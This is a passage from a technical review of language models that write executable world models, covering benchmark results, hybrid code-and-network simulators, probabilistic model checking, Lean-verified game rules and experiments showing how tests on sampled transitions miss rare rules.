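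The descriptions explain each action in general terms but deliberately leave out its preconditions and effects, which the language model has to infer from its knowledge of how such worlds work. Hu and colleagues compared the output with the original file using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model leaves out correct conditions or adds wrong ones. Each table cell gives the score for the first attempt, then the score after up to three rounds of correcting syntax errors.

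| Model | Files that run (%) | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 → 89.1 | 57.6 → 65.0 | 58.8 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.4 → 79.2 | 45.1 → 58.6 | 46.7 → 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 → 75.2 | 49.3 → 56.4 | 47.8 → 56.7 |
| o3-mini | 54.5 → 84.2 | 36.8 → 50.4 | 39.4 → 53.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 → 64.4 | 37.4 → 44.0 | 38.4 → 45.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two examples | 78.2 → 88.1 | 65.6 → 71.3 | 67.2 → 73.4 |

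These models are well behind current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now, but their errors are more informative. Files that don't run appear to get an F1 score of zero. If so, DeepSeek-R1's files that ran at the first attempt averaged about 80 on preconditions, and those that ran only after correction averaged about 44. Fixing the syntax got more files to run, but the rules in those files were often wrong.

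In a manual review of Claude's output, Hu and colleagues found that most errors came from missing preconditions or effects. Scores rose when the descriptions stated the rules outright, so much of the difficulty was in inferring unstated rules. Another language model wouldn't have been a reliable check, since when Claude and human annotators looked for errors in the same files, their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

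Some subjects may not suit programs. Li and colleagues sort text-based world models by subject and form. They list programs for physical worlds such as game physics, digital worlds such as websites and command lines, and abstract worlds such as planning problems. They list none for social worlds, where a model has to predict what people will say or want. The social models they list use ordinary language or structured records, and one was trained on 384,000 human conversations.

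### What video models cover

Neural predictors trained on video reach much further, because they need neither symbols nor stated rules. Recent interactive systems include Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) and, from 2026, Matrix-Game 3.0, DreamX-World 1.0 and LingBot-World 2.0. A user steers these systems with actions or text, and the network generates what the user would see next. Such networks learn how people, animals, objects and landscapes look and move from large amounts of video. A conventional game engine can draw such scenes too, but someone first has to prepare the 3D models, animations and physical responses.

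Chen and colleagues argue that video is a poor source for learning rules because it shows only their results. A game's code determines every frame of a gameplay video, but the network isn't given the code. The video also leaves out what happens off screen. Training clips usually provide less than a minute of context, whereas an event's consequences can take days or years to develop. In tests with LingBot-World 2.0, they found that text and camera inputs didn't give precise control over the camera's path or characters' movements.

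They are promoting a rival system, and their comparisons consist of sample videos without scores. They accept that more training data could improve video models somewhat. But checking such a model for safety would still be hard, because someone would have to define an event such as an overflow in terms of pixels or train another network to recognise it.

### Combining code with networks

Chen and colleagues' system tries to combine the benefits of programs and neural networks by dividing the state in two. The executable state contains the rules, the event history, and each character's position and attributes. The visual state contains appearance and fine movement. Code updates the executable state and draws a rough video that guides the neural network.

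When a character attacks in a game, code determines whether the blow lands, based on the distance to the target and the weapon's range, and a person can read that rule. The network determines how the blow looks and how the bodies move. People can also inspect the rough video and trace everything in it back to a variable. But when a coding agent decides, for instance, how a city responds to its ruler's death, people can read only the code it writes, not its reasoning.

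Details that exist only in the pictures are less likely to persist. The prototype generates about five seconds at a time, and for each new section the network uses only the last 1.4 seconds of the previous one, along with a fixed reference image. If the network adds a puddle that the code doesn't record, nothing ensures that it will still be there when the player returns.

The prototype is also far from a general simulator. The researchers trained the video network on about 5.6 hours of gameplay and gave the coding agent existing game code for controls and collisions. A person played a simple version of the world, and the network generated the realistic video afterwards. Chen and colleagues say coding agents still struggle to write very complex game mechanics from scratch.

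HDTwinGen combines code and networks differently, by adding their predictions together:

rate of change = written equation + network's correction.

Suppose the equation predicts that a tumour will grow by 12 units in a week, and the network subtracts 5. A doctor can read the equation and see where the 12 comes from. She has to query the network to learn about the 5, and she can't tell from the equation whether the correction for an unusual patient would be 5 or 50. Because the two parts are added, an engineer could record the correction at every step, or cap it at, say, 6 units to keep the total within 6 units of the equation's prediction.

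A large correction from the network may hide a mistake in the equation, and even a small one doesn't prove that the equation is right. If the equation has the wrong growth rate, for example, the network can learn to compensate, and the combined model will still fit the data. APHYNITY, an older hybrid in Holt and colleagues' comparison, discourages this by penalising large corrections. HDTwinGen also lets the user ask for equations alone, which makes every part of the model readable but may make its predictions less accurate.

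## What can be proved about a generated program?

If a world model consists entirely of code, people can test it on records and also work out what it predicts in situations that no record contains. The table lists four kinds of check, from weakest to strongest, with an example of what each could establish about the tank program.

| Check | What the program must provide | Example for the tank program |
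|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded steps | A function that runs | Its predictions agree with the record |
| Enumeration of every reachable state | A finite number of states, and every possible next state for each | An overflow is possible |
| Probabilistic model checking | The same, plus the probability of each next state | The probability of an overflow within 1,000 steps is 0.153 |
| Machine-checked proof | A definition in the language of a proof assistant | The probability of an overflow within t steps is at most t × p/2, for every t and every jam probability p |

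Software enumerates the tank's states by starting at level 1, listing every level that could come next, and repeating this for each new level. Level 1 leads to levels 1 and 2, level 2 leads to all three, and level 3 leads only to itself, so an overflow is possible. A probabilistic model checker explores the same states and also computes with their probabilities.

In a proof assistant, a person or a language model writes a proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. The proof in the last row is short. An overflow requires a jam and then an unlucky flip, so its probability is at most p/2 in any one step and at most tp/2 over t steps. With p = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this limit is 0.5, which is much looser than 0.153, but the proof holds for every jam probability and any number of steps.

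Only replay compares the program with the real tank. The stronger checks reveal more about the program, but not whether it matches the tank.

### From Python to a model checker

The tank's `step` function can't go straight into a model checker, because each call returns one random level. The checker needs every possible next level with its probability, so a programmer would have to rewrite the function:

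```python
def delta(level):                 # all outcomes, with probabilities
    if level == 1:
        return [(0.5, 1), (0.5, 2)]
    if level == 2:
        return [(0.999, 1), (0.0005, 2), (0.0005, 3)]
    return [(1, 3)]
```

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Stormvogel, a Python library that accepts functions of roughly this form and prepares them for the model checker Storm. The paper's example is a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A small version has 90 states and the full game has about 22,500.

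The programmer has to keep the number of states finite. If the tank's state included a count of the steps so far, every step would create a new state and the enumeration would never end. Stormvogel stops at a size limit to prevent this. The programmer also has to define when two states are equal. If that definition ignores a variable that affects future behavior, Stormvogel will merge states that behave differently.

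Unrestricted Python causes other problems too. A function can read the clock, change a variable outside the declared state, or loop forever. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will ever reach a given state. Model checkers avoid this problem by accepting only restricted languages, such as PRISM. As *Improving Probabilistic Bisimulation for MDPs Using Machine Learning* (2023) explains, a PRISM program has variables with declared ranges and "guarded commands", which pair a condition with possible updates. Here is the tank in PRISM:

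```
dtmc
module tank
  level : [1..3] init 1;
  [] level=1 -> 0.5:(level'=1) + 0.5:(level'=2);
  [] level=2 -> 0.999:(level'=1) + 0.0005:(level'=2)
              + 0.0005:(level'=3);
  [] level=3 -> (level'=3);
endmodule
```

Translation can introduce new mistakes. If the programmer types 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 for the three outcomes at level 2, the probabilities still add up to 1, so the checker will accept the mistranslated program, and its results will be correct only for that program. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026) proves the correctness of a translation from a formal notation for communication protocols into PRISM, but first has to define mathematically how programs in both languages run. A similar proof for Python would need a definition of every Python feature that a generated program might use, so it would be much easier to make the language model write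 in a small subset of Python.

Schwoebel and colleagues handle chance by storing a random seed in the state, so anyone can replay a run exactly. This is less suited to model checking, because the checker would have to treat every seed as a separate state and still wouldn't get the probabilities directly.

### The tank's chance of overflowing

Let aₜ be the probability that the tank overflows within t steps from level 1, and bₜ the same probability from level 2. Both are 0 when t is 0. To get the probabilities for t + 1 steps, the checker considers where the first step could lead:

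- aₜ₊₁ = 0.5aₜ + 0.5bₜ
- bₜ₊₁ = 0.999aₜ + 0.0005bₜ + 0.0005

The final 0.0005 in the second line is the probability of overflowing immediately.

| Steps | From level 1 | From level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.000500 |
| 2 | 0.000250 | 0.000500 |
| 3 | 0.000375 | 0.000750 |
| 4 | 0.000563 | 0.000875 |
| 100 | 0.0164 | 0.0168 |
| 1,000 | 0.153 | 0.154 |

A fault that looks negligible in a single step therefore causes an overflow in about 15 per cent of 1,000-step runs. Starting from level 1, the tank takes 5,998 steps on average to overflow.

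A model checker can also show how much the answer depends on an uncertain number. With a jam probability of 0.002, the chance of an overflow within 1,000 steps rises to 28 per cent, and with 0.0005 it falls to 8 per cent. Storm accepts ranges of probabilities, so an engineer who knows only that the true value lies between those two could get the lowest and highest chance of an overflow. If the program doesn't specify which actions the controller takes, Storm can find the ones that minimise or maximise that chance.

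If the program leaves out the jam, level 2 always leads to level 1, and the second equation becomes bₜ₊₁ = aₜ. Both probabilities start at 0, so they stay at 0. This is a valid proof that the tank in the program never overflows, but it doesn't apply to a real tank whose drain can jam.

### Do language models write PRISM programs?

Few published papers seem to have a language model write a PRISM program as a world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a loop in which a language model turns an agent's observations into a PRISM program, a checker such as Storm reports where the program violates the specification, and the language model revises it. The paper is a research agenda and reports no results. Delgrange expects problems, including inconsistent programs and slow verification when the loop has to run many times.

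Other work combines language models and model checkers differently. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses Storm to check the actions a language model chooses in an environment that a person supplies in PRISM. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses PRISM to analyse the text a language model produces. TEXT2WORLD, described earlier, is the closest large test of language models writing formal world models, but it used a planning notation without probabilities.

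### The Algebraic World Model

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) presents AWM, a system that uses machine-checked proof for deterministic games. A language model learns the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games by playing, then writes them in the proof assistant Lean 4. AWM works in three stages.

The agent first explores the game and writes "concepts" in Python. Each concept contains a claim in words, a condition for when it applies, and a checker that labels each recorded transition as consistent with the claim, contrary to it, or outside its scope. After each batch of actions, AWM runs every checker on every recorded transition. The agent can't continue playing until it has revised or withdrawn every concept that fails. Over the benchmark's 25 public games, the agent wrote 742 concepts and withdrew 143.

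AWM then reorganises the concepts into typed objects, such as tiles and buttons, and rules about them. It can split a component into simpler parts, combine several into one, replace similar rules with a general one, or divide a rule that is too broad. Pan and colleagues define these operations using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, and Lean checks a formal statement of each change. AWM also tests the new rules on examples. They must give the same verdicts as the old rules on recorded transitions and still reject every corrupted transition that the old rules rejected. AWM creates up to 120 corrupted transitions per game, for example by altering a few cells of a real screen.

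In the game lp85, buttons move coloured tiles, and a player wins by filling every slot with a tile of the right colour. The agent wrote 11 concepts about four kinds of button. AWM replaced them with the single rule that pressing a button rearranges the tiles. The new rule rejected all 55 corrupted transitions that the old concepts had rejected, and 21 more. It also makes it easy to prove that if someone repaints the only yellow tile, no sequence of presses can fill a yellow slot, because rearranging tiles never changes how many there are of each colour.

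Simplification also helped the rules apply to new situations. In the game ls20, the original concepts deducted energy for walking into a wall only on the two levels where the agent had done so, while the simplified rule deducted it on every level. On screens the agent had never seen, the original concepts accepted 67 to 70 per cent of real transitions, and the simplified rules accepted more than 99 per cent.

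In the final stage, AWM writes the rules as Lean definitions. Lean replayed the winning runs for all 183 levels and found that the model matched the record on everything the model represents. The check covers 220 of the 283 rules, since the other 63 stayed in Python. AWM scored 99.9 out of 100 on the public games, but three systems that don't write Lean proofs scored 99, 100 and 100. The proofs are instead useful for showing that a level can't be won.

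To prove this, AWM can look for a property that no action changes, like the number of tiles of each colour. When actions use up a budget, it can instead find a function V that never overestimates the remaining cost. If action a takes the game from state w to state w′, V must satisfy

V(w) ≤ cost(w, a) + V(w′)

for every legal action, and V must be at most 0 when the player has won. Adding these inequalities along any winning sequence shows that its total cost is at least V(w₀), where w₀ is the starting state. In the three-floor lift, suppose the goal is floor 3 and each press costs 1. Setting V to 2, 1 and 0 on floors 1, 2 and 3 satisfies every inequality, so nobody can get from floor 1 to floor 3 with a budget of 1. Lean only has to check the inequalities, and it doesn't matter how the agent found V.

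### Six proofs about two impossible levels

Pan and colleagues tested this on two modified levels of sc25, a game in which a block moves through a grid and casts spells. They searched the real game exhaustively and found that winning takes at least 19 units on one level and 36 on the other. They then set the budgets to 18 and 35, one unit too few to win. Each agent played each level in three separate runs, with up to eight attempts per run. AWM used Claude Opus 5.5, so the comparison with that model alone shows what the method adds.

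| Agent | Runs with a Lean proof | Runs that claimed the level was impossible | Correct minimum cost at first | Correct after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The proof column overstates the difference, because the researchers asked only AWM for Lean proofs and gave it a Lean template. The other agents could use any form of argument. The minimum costs are a fairer comparison, and AWM did better on those too. On the first of the two levels, GPT-6 Astra found a winning route with a cost of 22 and wrongly treated that as the minimum.

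AWM also initially got the minimum cost wrong in two runs, giving 20 instead of 19 in one and 47 instead of 36 in the other. Both proofs were valid for the rules the agent had learned, but those rules were stricter than the game's. In the first run, the learned rules did not let the block collect fuel by growing onto it. In the second, the agent attributed a failed shot to the target's distance, when terrain had blocked the shot.

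Both runs still reached the right verdict, since the levels were impossible at the chosen budgets. But with a budget of 40 on the second level, the same rules would have allowed a valid proof that a winnable level was impossible. This is the same kind of mistake as leaving the jam out of the tank program, where a missing transition makes an event look impossible.

The researchers then told the agents with wrong costs that a lower-cost win existed, but not its cost, its route or which rule was faulty. Within four more attempts, both AWM runs found their mistakes, corrected the costs and wrote new proofs. GPT-6 Astra also corrected both of its wrong costs, without proofs, while Claude alone corrected neither. AWM's instructions also told it to relax its rules and test the alternatives in the game. More importantly, the feedback came from people who already knew the answer. Someone modelling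 a hospital or a chemical plant would have no one to tell them that their proof relied on a model with a missing rule.

### When a proof about the model applies to the game

Pan and colleagues give a condition under which a proof that a task is impossible in the model also holds in the real environment. It holds if the model is a "sufficient cover" of the task, meaning that the model can reproduce, step by step, every optimal winning sequence in the environment. For tasks with a budget, the optimal sequences are those that use the least of it. If the real level had any winning sequence, it would have an optimal one. The model would reproduce that sequence, which contradicts the proof that the model contains no win.

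The condition allows the model to get other things wrong, as long as it covers the shortest winning sequences. But it is hard to use in advance. A truly impossible level has no winning sequences, so every model meets the condition automatically. Once someone has proved a level impossible in the model, the condition holds exactly when the level is impossible in reality, so establishing the condition is no easier than establishing that the level is really impossible.

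The researchers instead checked the proofs against the game's own code. They generated every transition within the budget from a fixed starting position and tested whether the inequality or invariant from each proof held. Five of the six proofs passed, but two of these came from the runs corrected after feedback. The researchers also had to extend all three proofs on the second level to cover transitions that the models had missed. The sixth proof failed even though its run had reported the correct minimum of 19. The run's rules let the block collect fuel where the game does not and missed a refund elsewhere.

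These checks require the complete environment as a program. That is possible for a game, and the researchers had already used the game's program to find the minimum costs by search. A real tank has no such program, which is why someone would want a world model of it.

Pan and colleagues also introduced errors on purpose to see which ones their verification would catch.

| Error | Caught |
|---|---|
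| Invalid proof certificate | 12 of 12 |
| Difference between the Python and Lean models | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 3 of 3 |
| Theorem true only because nothing meets its conditions | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or model version | 0 of 6 |

The verification caught every error in the reasoning but did not detect any wrong rules. Only further play can reveal a wrong rule, but a proof can help an agent decide what to test. In another experiment, Claude received a model with one faulty rule, a valid proof based on that model, and 50 actions in the real game. It had to find a transition that the model predicted wrongly. On the first level, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. When the researchers also listed the rules that the proof relied on, it succeeded in 29, almost as many as the 30 when they named the faulty rule. On the second level, which was much harder, the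 list raised the number of successes only from 1 to 3 out of 21, even with 5,000 actions.

All of these games are deterministic and give immediate feedback. AWM has not been tried on random events or delayed effects, so the tests do not cover even the three-level tank, with its rare jam.

### Does verified code only move the gap?

Schwoebel and colleagues argue that programs "relocate" the gap between a model and the world rather than remove it. If a program exactly reproduces the declared rules, they say, any remaining error must come from the specification or from perception. For the tank, a description that omits jams would be an error of specification, and a sensor that confuses levels 1 and 2 would cause an error of perception.

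In their experiments, they described the rules of three simulated worlds to a language model with 7 billion parameters, then compared the programs it wrote with hand-written ones. The model's programs were right at every step of all 24 rollouts, each 20 steps long. When the same model predicted each state directly, it made at least one error in every rollout. In these worlds, however, the rules that people declared were the true rules by construction, so the specification could not be wrong.

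In another test, the language model received 1,000 random transitions and no rules, and its programs were right on 43 per cent of the test cases, compared with 100 per cent when it had the rules. A larger coding model reproduced about 90 per cent of the recorded transitions but got 33 per cent of the test cases right. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that random play rarely reached the states that would reveal one of the rules. The researchers then listed 108 possible versions of the rules and had an agent choose the actions that best distinguished them. The agent identified the true version after 11.2 transitions on average, while random play failed to identify it in two of the five cases within its limit.

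Errors can also enter while the language model turns correct rules into code. In one experiment, every program from a 3-billion-parameter model passed the acceptance test, yet none was right on every branch. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 100 per cent with four interacting rules to 53 per cent with eight and 15 per cent with 16. Both language models are small, and AWM's world models of ARC-AGI-3 games have a median of ten rules, so the limit is probably higher now. But the claim about relocating the gap depends on the program matching its specification, which the acceptance test doesn't establish.

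Comparing several independently written programs can catch some of these mistakes. In one test with 30 programs, checking for disagreement with the majority flagged every wrong prediction and no correct ones. The method misses a mistake when all the programs misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

The paper mainly proposes training language models on runs of many verified programs. If a program is wrong, the model learns its errors. Replacing all the correct answers in the training data with plausible wrong ones reduced the trained model's accuracy on new worlds from 35 to 19 per cent.

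Moving the gap into a specification still helps, because people can read and debate a specification, and they might notice that it never mentions a jam. But AWM caught none of 18 wrong rules, which shows that formal checks won't reveal such an omission.

### What can be proved about neural predictors?

In a very small world, a neural predictor is no harder to check than a program. An engineer could query it once for each level of the tank, record the three predicted distributions, and give them to a model checker. Gross and colleagues do something similar for a language model that chooses actions. Their tool queries the language model for an action in each state, follows only the states those actions can lead to, and sends the result to the model checker Storm. In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares, where it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The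 method works for any network architecture because it uses only the network's output for each input. The researchers fix the random seeds so that the same input always gives the same output.

A table is impossible for most images, since even black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels have 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. A verifier then has to handle whole ranges of inputs at once, which becomes difficult as a network grows. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the verifier can't rule out either case for 30 such units, it may have to check over a billion combinations. It can save time by using rough limits for each unit, but the errors in these limits can build up from layer to layer until the result is too loose to be useful.

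Gross and colleagues say that most methods for verifying networks depend on the network's architecture and size. The methods they cite for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, address classification, for instance whether a small change to the input can change the answer. This is a much narrower problem than proving that a simulator's predictions stay safe over many steps. Delgrange says that methods which build verification into training need an accurate model of the dangers, need known and differentiable dynamics, or don't scale to large domains. Neither paper reports a proof about a video model as large as the ones in the previous section.

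Another approach is to learn a simpler model and measure its error. A network compresses the observations into abstract states, a model checker analyses the transitions between them, and a separate calculation estimates how far these transitions differ from the real ones. Suppose that in every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the real probability. Then its probability of an overflow within t steps is within tε of the real one.

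The same calculation would work for a generated program. The tank program without the jam has an ε of 0.001, because it gives probability 1 to an outcome whose real probability is 0.999. It predicts no overflows, so the real chance of an overflow within 100 steps is at most 0.1. This limit is loose, since the true chance is 0.016, but using it is much better than assuming the tank can never overflow. Over 1,000 steps, the limit reaches 1 and is useless to the engineer.

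The hard part is measuring ε. Delgrange says that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the agent has explored every state or that its data always come from the same distribution. In one example, a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor considers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never recorded the forklifts that drive there. An error estimate based on the corridor would not account for the forklifts either, so Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified.

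## Which errors pass a test on sampled transitions?

A test on sampled transitions can expose a missing rule only if the rule applies somewhere in the sample. Suppose the rule shows itself in a fraction r of episodes. One episode misses it with probability 1 − r, so if the episodes are independent, N of them all miss it with probability

(1 − r)^N.

A test on 40 sampled episodes has a 1.5 per cent chance of missing a rule that appears in one episode in ten, and a 67 per cent chance of missing a rule that appears in one in a hundred.

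Suppose engineers log 40 episodes of the tank, each starting at level 1 and lasting 20 steps. The controller opens the drain about 6.4 times per episode, or 258 times in total, and each opening has a 0.001 chance of a jam. The probability that the logs contain no jam is 0.999²⁵⁸, or about 0.77. If they contain none, a program that omits jams is consistent with every recorded step and passes the test, although the real tank overflows in about 15 per cent of 1,000-step runs. The engineers would need about 465 episodes to bring the chance of recording no jam below 0.05.

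If a researcher tests a finished program on N fresh episodes and finds no error, the same formula gives 95 per cent confidence that its errors would appear in at most about 3/N of such episodes. For 40 episodes the limit is 7.5 per cent, which is far too high to rule out a jam that appears in 0.64 per cent of episodes. The limit holds only for episodes of the same kind. Researchers often collect episodes by acting at random, but a planner may spend much of its time in states that random actions hardly ever reach.

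### Small games with complete rules

Javier Aguilar Martín studied this difference in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (July 2026). He is the only author of this preprint and its August sequel, and designed most of the test cases so that such errors could occur. The studies can therefore show that a problem exists and how it works, but not how common it is in practice.

He began with games whose written rules were complete: a 6 × 6 version of tic-tac-toe, the 5 × 5 chess game that Lehrach and colleagues invented, and a board game called Trike. Two small OpenAI models wrote 30 programs, and 23 of them reproduced 40 random games perfectly. He found no hidden problem in those 23, whose accuracy on the states that a planner visited was at most 0.8 percentage points lower than on the random games. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, one program matched the true rules in all 5,478 reachable states,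 so it has no error that could affect play. For the larger games, the result covers only the states he checked.

He then looked for a rule that random players rarely trigger but good players often do, and found none among the Connect Four variants he tried. Every added rule that strongly affected good play also decided at least 12 per cent of random games, so a test on 40 random games would miss such a rule less than 1 per cent of the time.

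### A tiebreak that random games rarely reach

The 5 × 5 chess game was more suitable. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general, and random players often lose theirs early. Planners defend better, so many of their games reach the limit of 100 moves. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that awards these games to the player with more pieces. The tiebreak decides about half of the games between planners but only 2.5 per cent of random games, so the probability that it decides none of 40 random games is 0.36.

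He wrote one program by hand without the tiebreak, to measure the effect of that rule alone. He also had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from rules that omitted the tiebreak and 20 from the complete rules. Each program then guided a planner against an opponent that used the true rules and the same search. A draw counts as half a win.

| Program | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | 2,400 | 0.495 |
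| Handwritten, without the tiebreak | 2,400 | 0.404 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, tiebreak left out (9 programs that passed) | 1,080 | 0.345 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, complete rules (20 programs that passed) | 2,400 | 0.471 |

Leaving out the tiebreak lowered the handwritten program's win rate by 0.091 (95 per cent interval 0.065 to 0.117). A program without the tiebreak still reaches 100 per cent transition accuracy whenever the sample includes no tiebreak, and it is right about more than 98 per cent of the states its own planner visits. The few states it gets wrong barely affect its average accuracy but often decide the game.

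For the generated programs, the test worked whenever its sample included a game that ended by the tiebreak. Ten samples did, and the test rejected all ten programs. All nine programs that passed came from samples without such a game. The remaining program failed for an unrelated reason. The nine that passed lost more than the handwritten program, probably because they had other small mistakes too.

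Aguilar Martín varied the move limit to make the tiebreak rarer or more common in random play. He then multiplied the chance that a test misses the rule by the resulting loss.

| Random games the tiebreak decides | Chance that 40 games miss it | Expected loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 1% | 0.001 |
| 5.6% | 10% | 0.012 |
| 2.5% | 36% | 0.043 |
| 0.7% | 77% | 0.092 |

The second column follows from the formula above, which he proves. The last column also depends on measurement, because it assumes that a missed tiebreak always reduces performance by 0.12, a round number within the range of 0.091 to 0.131 that he measured at different sample sizes. Planners reached the move limit about equally often at three settings he tried, which supports a constant reduction, but this evidence comes from one game and one planner.

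### Showing the language model the missing rule

In the chess game, the language model did not add a missing rule even after it saw examples of it.

Aguilar Martín tried several ways of supplying examples of the tiebreak. He let the flawed program play, corrected its predictions with the true rules and added the results to the records. He also collected 54 real transitions in which the tiebreak mattered and constructed 120 artificial ones. None of these methods produced a program that included the rule. With the artificial examples, accuracy for the larger model, GPT-5.4, fell to 0.004, because the model changed correct rules to fit positions that can't arise in play. When he stated the tiebreak in the prompt, the language model encoded it on the first attempt and the planner won 53% of its games. Each condition used one program and at most 40 games, so the individual win rates are rough.

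He got the same result in a larger experiment, where he ran the process 120 times with two models and up to 200 games in the first batch. Every program lacked the tiebreak. He then discovered that his software had cut the error messages short, so the models had hardly ever seen the correct outcome. After he fixed this, all 12 new programs still lacked the tiebreak, although the language model had repaired everything else in nine of them.

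In a smaller check, three attempts with a Qwen model and two with Claude Sonnet also failed. Claude examined the conflicting records once and concluded that its program "already matched the specification". This suggests that the models failed partly because they followed the instructions when the examples contradicted them. The incomplete rules seem to have made games at the move limit a draw. In the WorldCoder experiments described earlier, GPT-4 had no written rules and learned from failed actions how keys work, so these chess results don't show that language models are generally unable to infer rules from examples.

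### Beacon: a wrong belief that passes 8,156 checks

A test on sampled transitions misses errors in the inference function, which estimates the hidden state in games such as poker, because each transition lists the full state rather than what a player can see. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe where neither player can see the centre square. When the prompt left out that rule, the generated program still predicted every transition correctly, but it gave the right view of the board in 2 per cent of cases and the right set of possible states in 18 per cent.

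Researchers can test the inference function separately, on observations from random games, but that test has the same weakness as a test on sampled transitions. A game called Beacon was invented to prove this. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. On each of eight turns, a player has one safe move, which depends on their type and the turn number, and any other move loses at once. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, and a player wins by guessing right when the other guesses wrong.

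The final guess is easy for a careful player because a single safe move reveals the opponent's type, so two players with correct programs always draw. A random player survives eight turns with probability 1/256, so two random players both reach the final round about once in 65,536 games.

He then wrote an inference function that is correct until the final round, where it gives the opposite type. Over 2,000 random games, it passed all 8,156 checks. A function with this error would pass them all 97 per cent of the time. In play, his function lost all 1,200 games to the correct one. He checked every combination of types and seats to prove that the losses follow from the rules.

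Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the error. That game reached the final round, and the function failed four of 8,190 checks.

Beacon is an extreme case, and no language model wrote the faulty function. Two small poker games showed no comparable problem. For Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, there is a proof that 80 random games very probably cover every situation a player can face. In Leduc poker, the longest betting sequences come from repeated raising, which good players mostly avoid, so random games covered the situations good players reached.

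### A cart that keeps driving at a wall

Physical systems also have rules that apply only in certain places. The August sequel, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), simulates a cart on a line, with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, behind a wall at position 8. With the true model, the planner drives the cart to the left and gets a return of about 17.8. With a model that lacks the wall, it drives the cart to the right, where it hits the wall. The model still predicts that the cart can pass, so the planner chooses the same plan at every step. The cart stays at the wall until the episode ends, and the return is about 0.02.

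Planners can turn a small error into a large loss in this way because they look for the highest predicted reward, which may be in a case the model gets wrong. He proves that if returns range from 0 to 1, the expected loss can't exceed the probability that the planner queries the model about such a case. Suppose the planner runs twice with the same random numbers, once with the correct model and once with the faulty one. The two runs are identical until the first query about a case the faulty model gets wrong, so without such a query they get the same return. Queries about states the planner only simulates count too. A second planning method, which seldom simulated crossing the wall, lost almost nothing with the same faulty model, but he tested it at only one setting. Seldom simulating such moves can also make it miss real rewards.

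Schwoebel and colleagues tested planning with an unreliable model in one of their simulated worlds. A planner scored 7.5 with a correct program, the same as with the true environment. With a language model that predicted each next state, it scored 0.0, below the 3.8 for random actions. The low score may come partly from replies in the wrong format, which the software treated as doing nothing. The planner also looked only two steps ahead with the language model, instead of three.

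To find out which errors a test catches, Aguilar Martín changed the cart's model in different ways and repeated the 40-episode test 300 times. The test ignored differences below 0.01.

| Error in the model | Share of tests passed | Effect on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| No wall at position 4 | 0.3% | Loses nearly all the reward |
| No wall at position 8 | 67% | Loses nearly all the reward |
| Drag 3% wrong everywhere | 99.7% | None |
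| Drag doubled everywhere | 0% | None |
| Mild, smooth slowdown near position 4 left out | 0% | None |

An error in a rule is dangerous when random actions rarely trigger the rule but it completely changes what happens next. A stricter tolerance would not reveal the missing wall, because the model is exactly right until the cart reaches it.

### What language models recovered from continuous data

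GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were given the cart's equations of motion but not told about the wall at position 8, which random actions reach in 1.1 per cent of episodes. Across 20 separate samples that missed the wall, every program passed the test but omitted the wall and left the cart pinned against it. The formula predicts that 63 per cent of samples will miss the wall. Of 40 independent samples, 20 did, and the difference is consistent with chance.

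When the sample contained a collision, the models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts on the cart and on a pendulum with a hard stop, although many attempts shared the same random numbers. Two of the six failures stopped the cart only under conditions like those in the sample, such as low speed close to the wall, and the test rejected them. The other four gave the pendulum the correct stop but also invented one on the opposite side, which the sample did not cover.

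This is very different from the chess result. Aguilar Martín thinks a sudden jump in the numbers is easier to learn from than a symbolic rule. But the success did not extend to two dimensions. In the third simulation, an object moves on a plane and sticks when it meets one of two patches. In 156 attempts with records that showed a patch, no program described the region correctly. These attempts covered both circular and square patches, and some had extra guidance and three times as many revisions. For the circular patches, half of the programs used a straight boundary. The test rejected nearly all of the faulty programs, so the error was much easier to detect than to repair.

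The models wrote the code for a circle whenever the prompt stated the whole rule. GPT-5.4 worked out the radius in all 20 attempts when the prompt gave the shape and the centres, but succeeded in none when the prompt gave only the shape. A standard least-squares fit recovered the circle in 12 of the same 20 samples. When the records included approaches to the patch from more directions, the fit succeeded in all 20 and GPT-5.4 still succeeded in none. An optimiser could therefore fit the parameters, as in HDTwinGen, once someone has proposed the right shape.

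### How small can the wrong region be?

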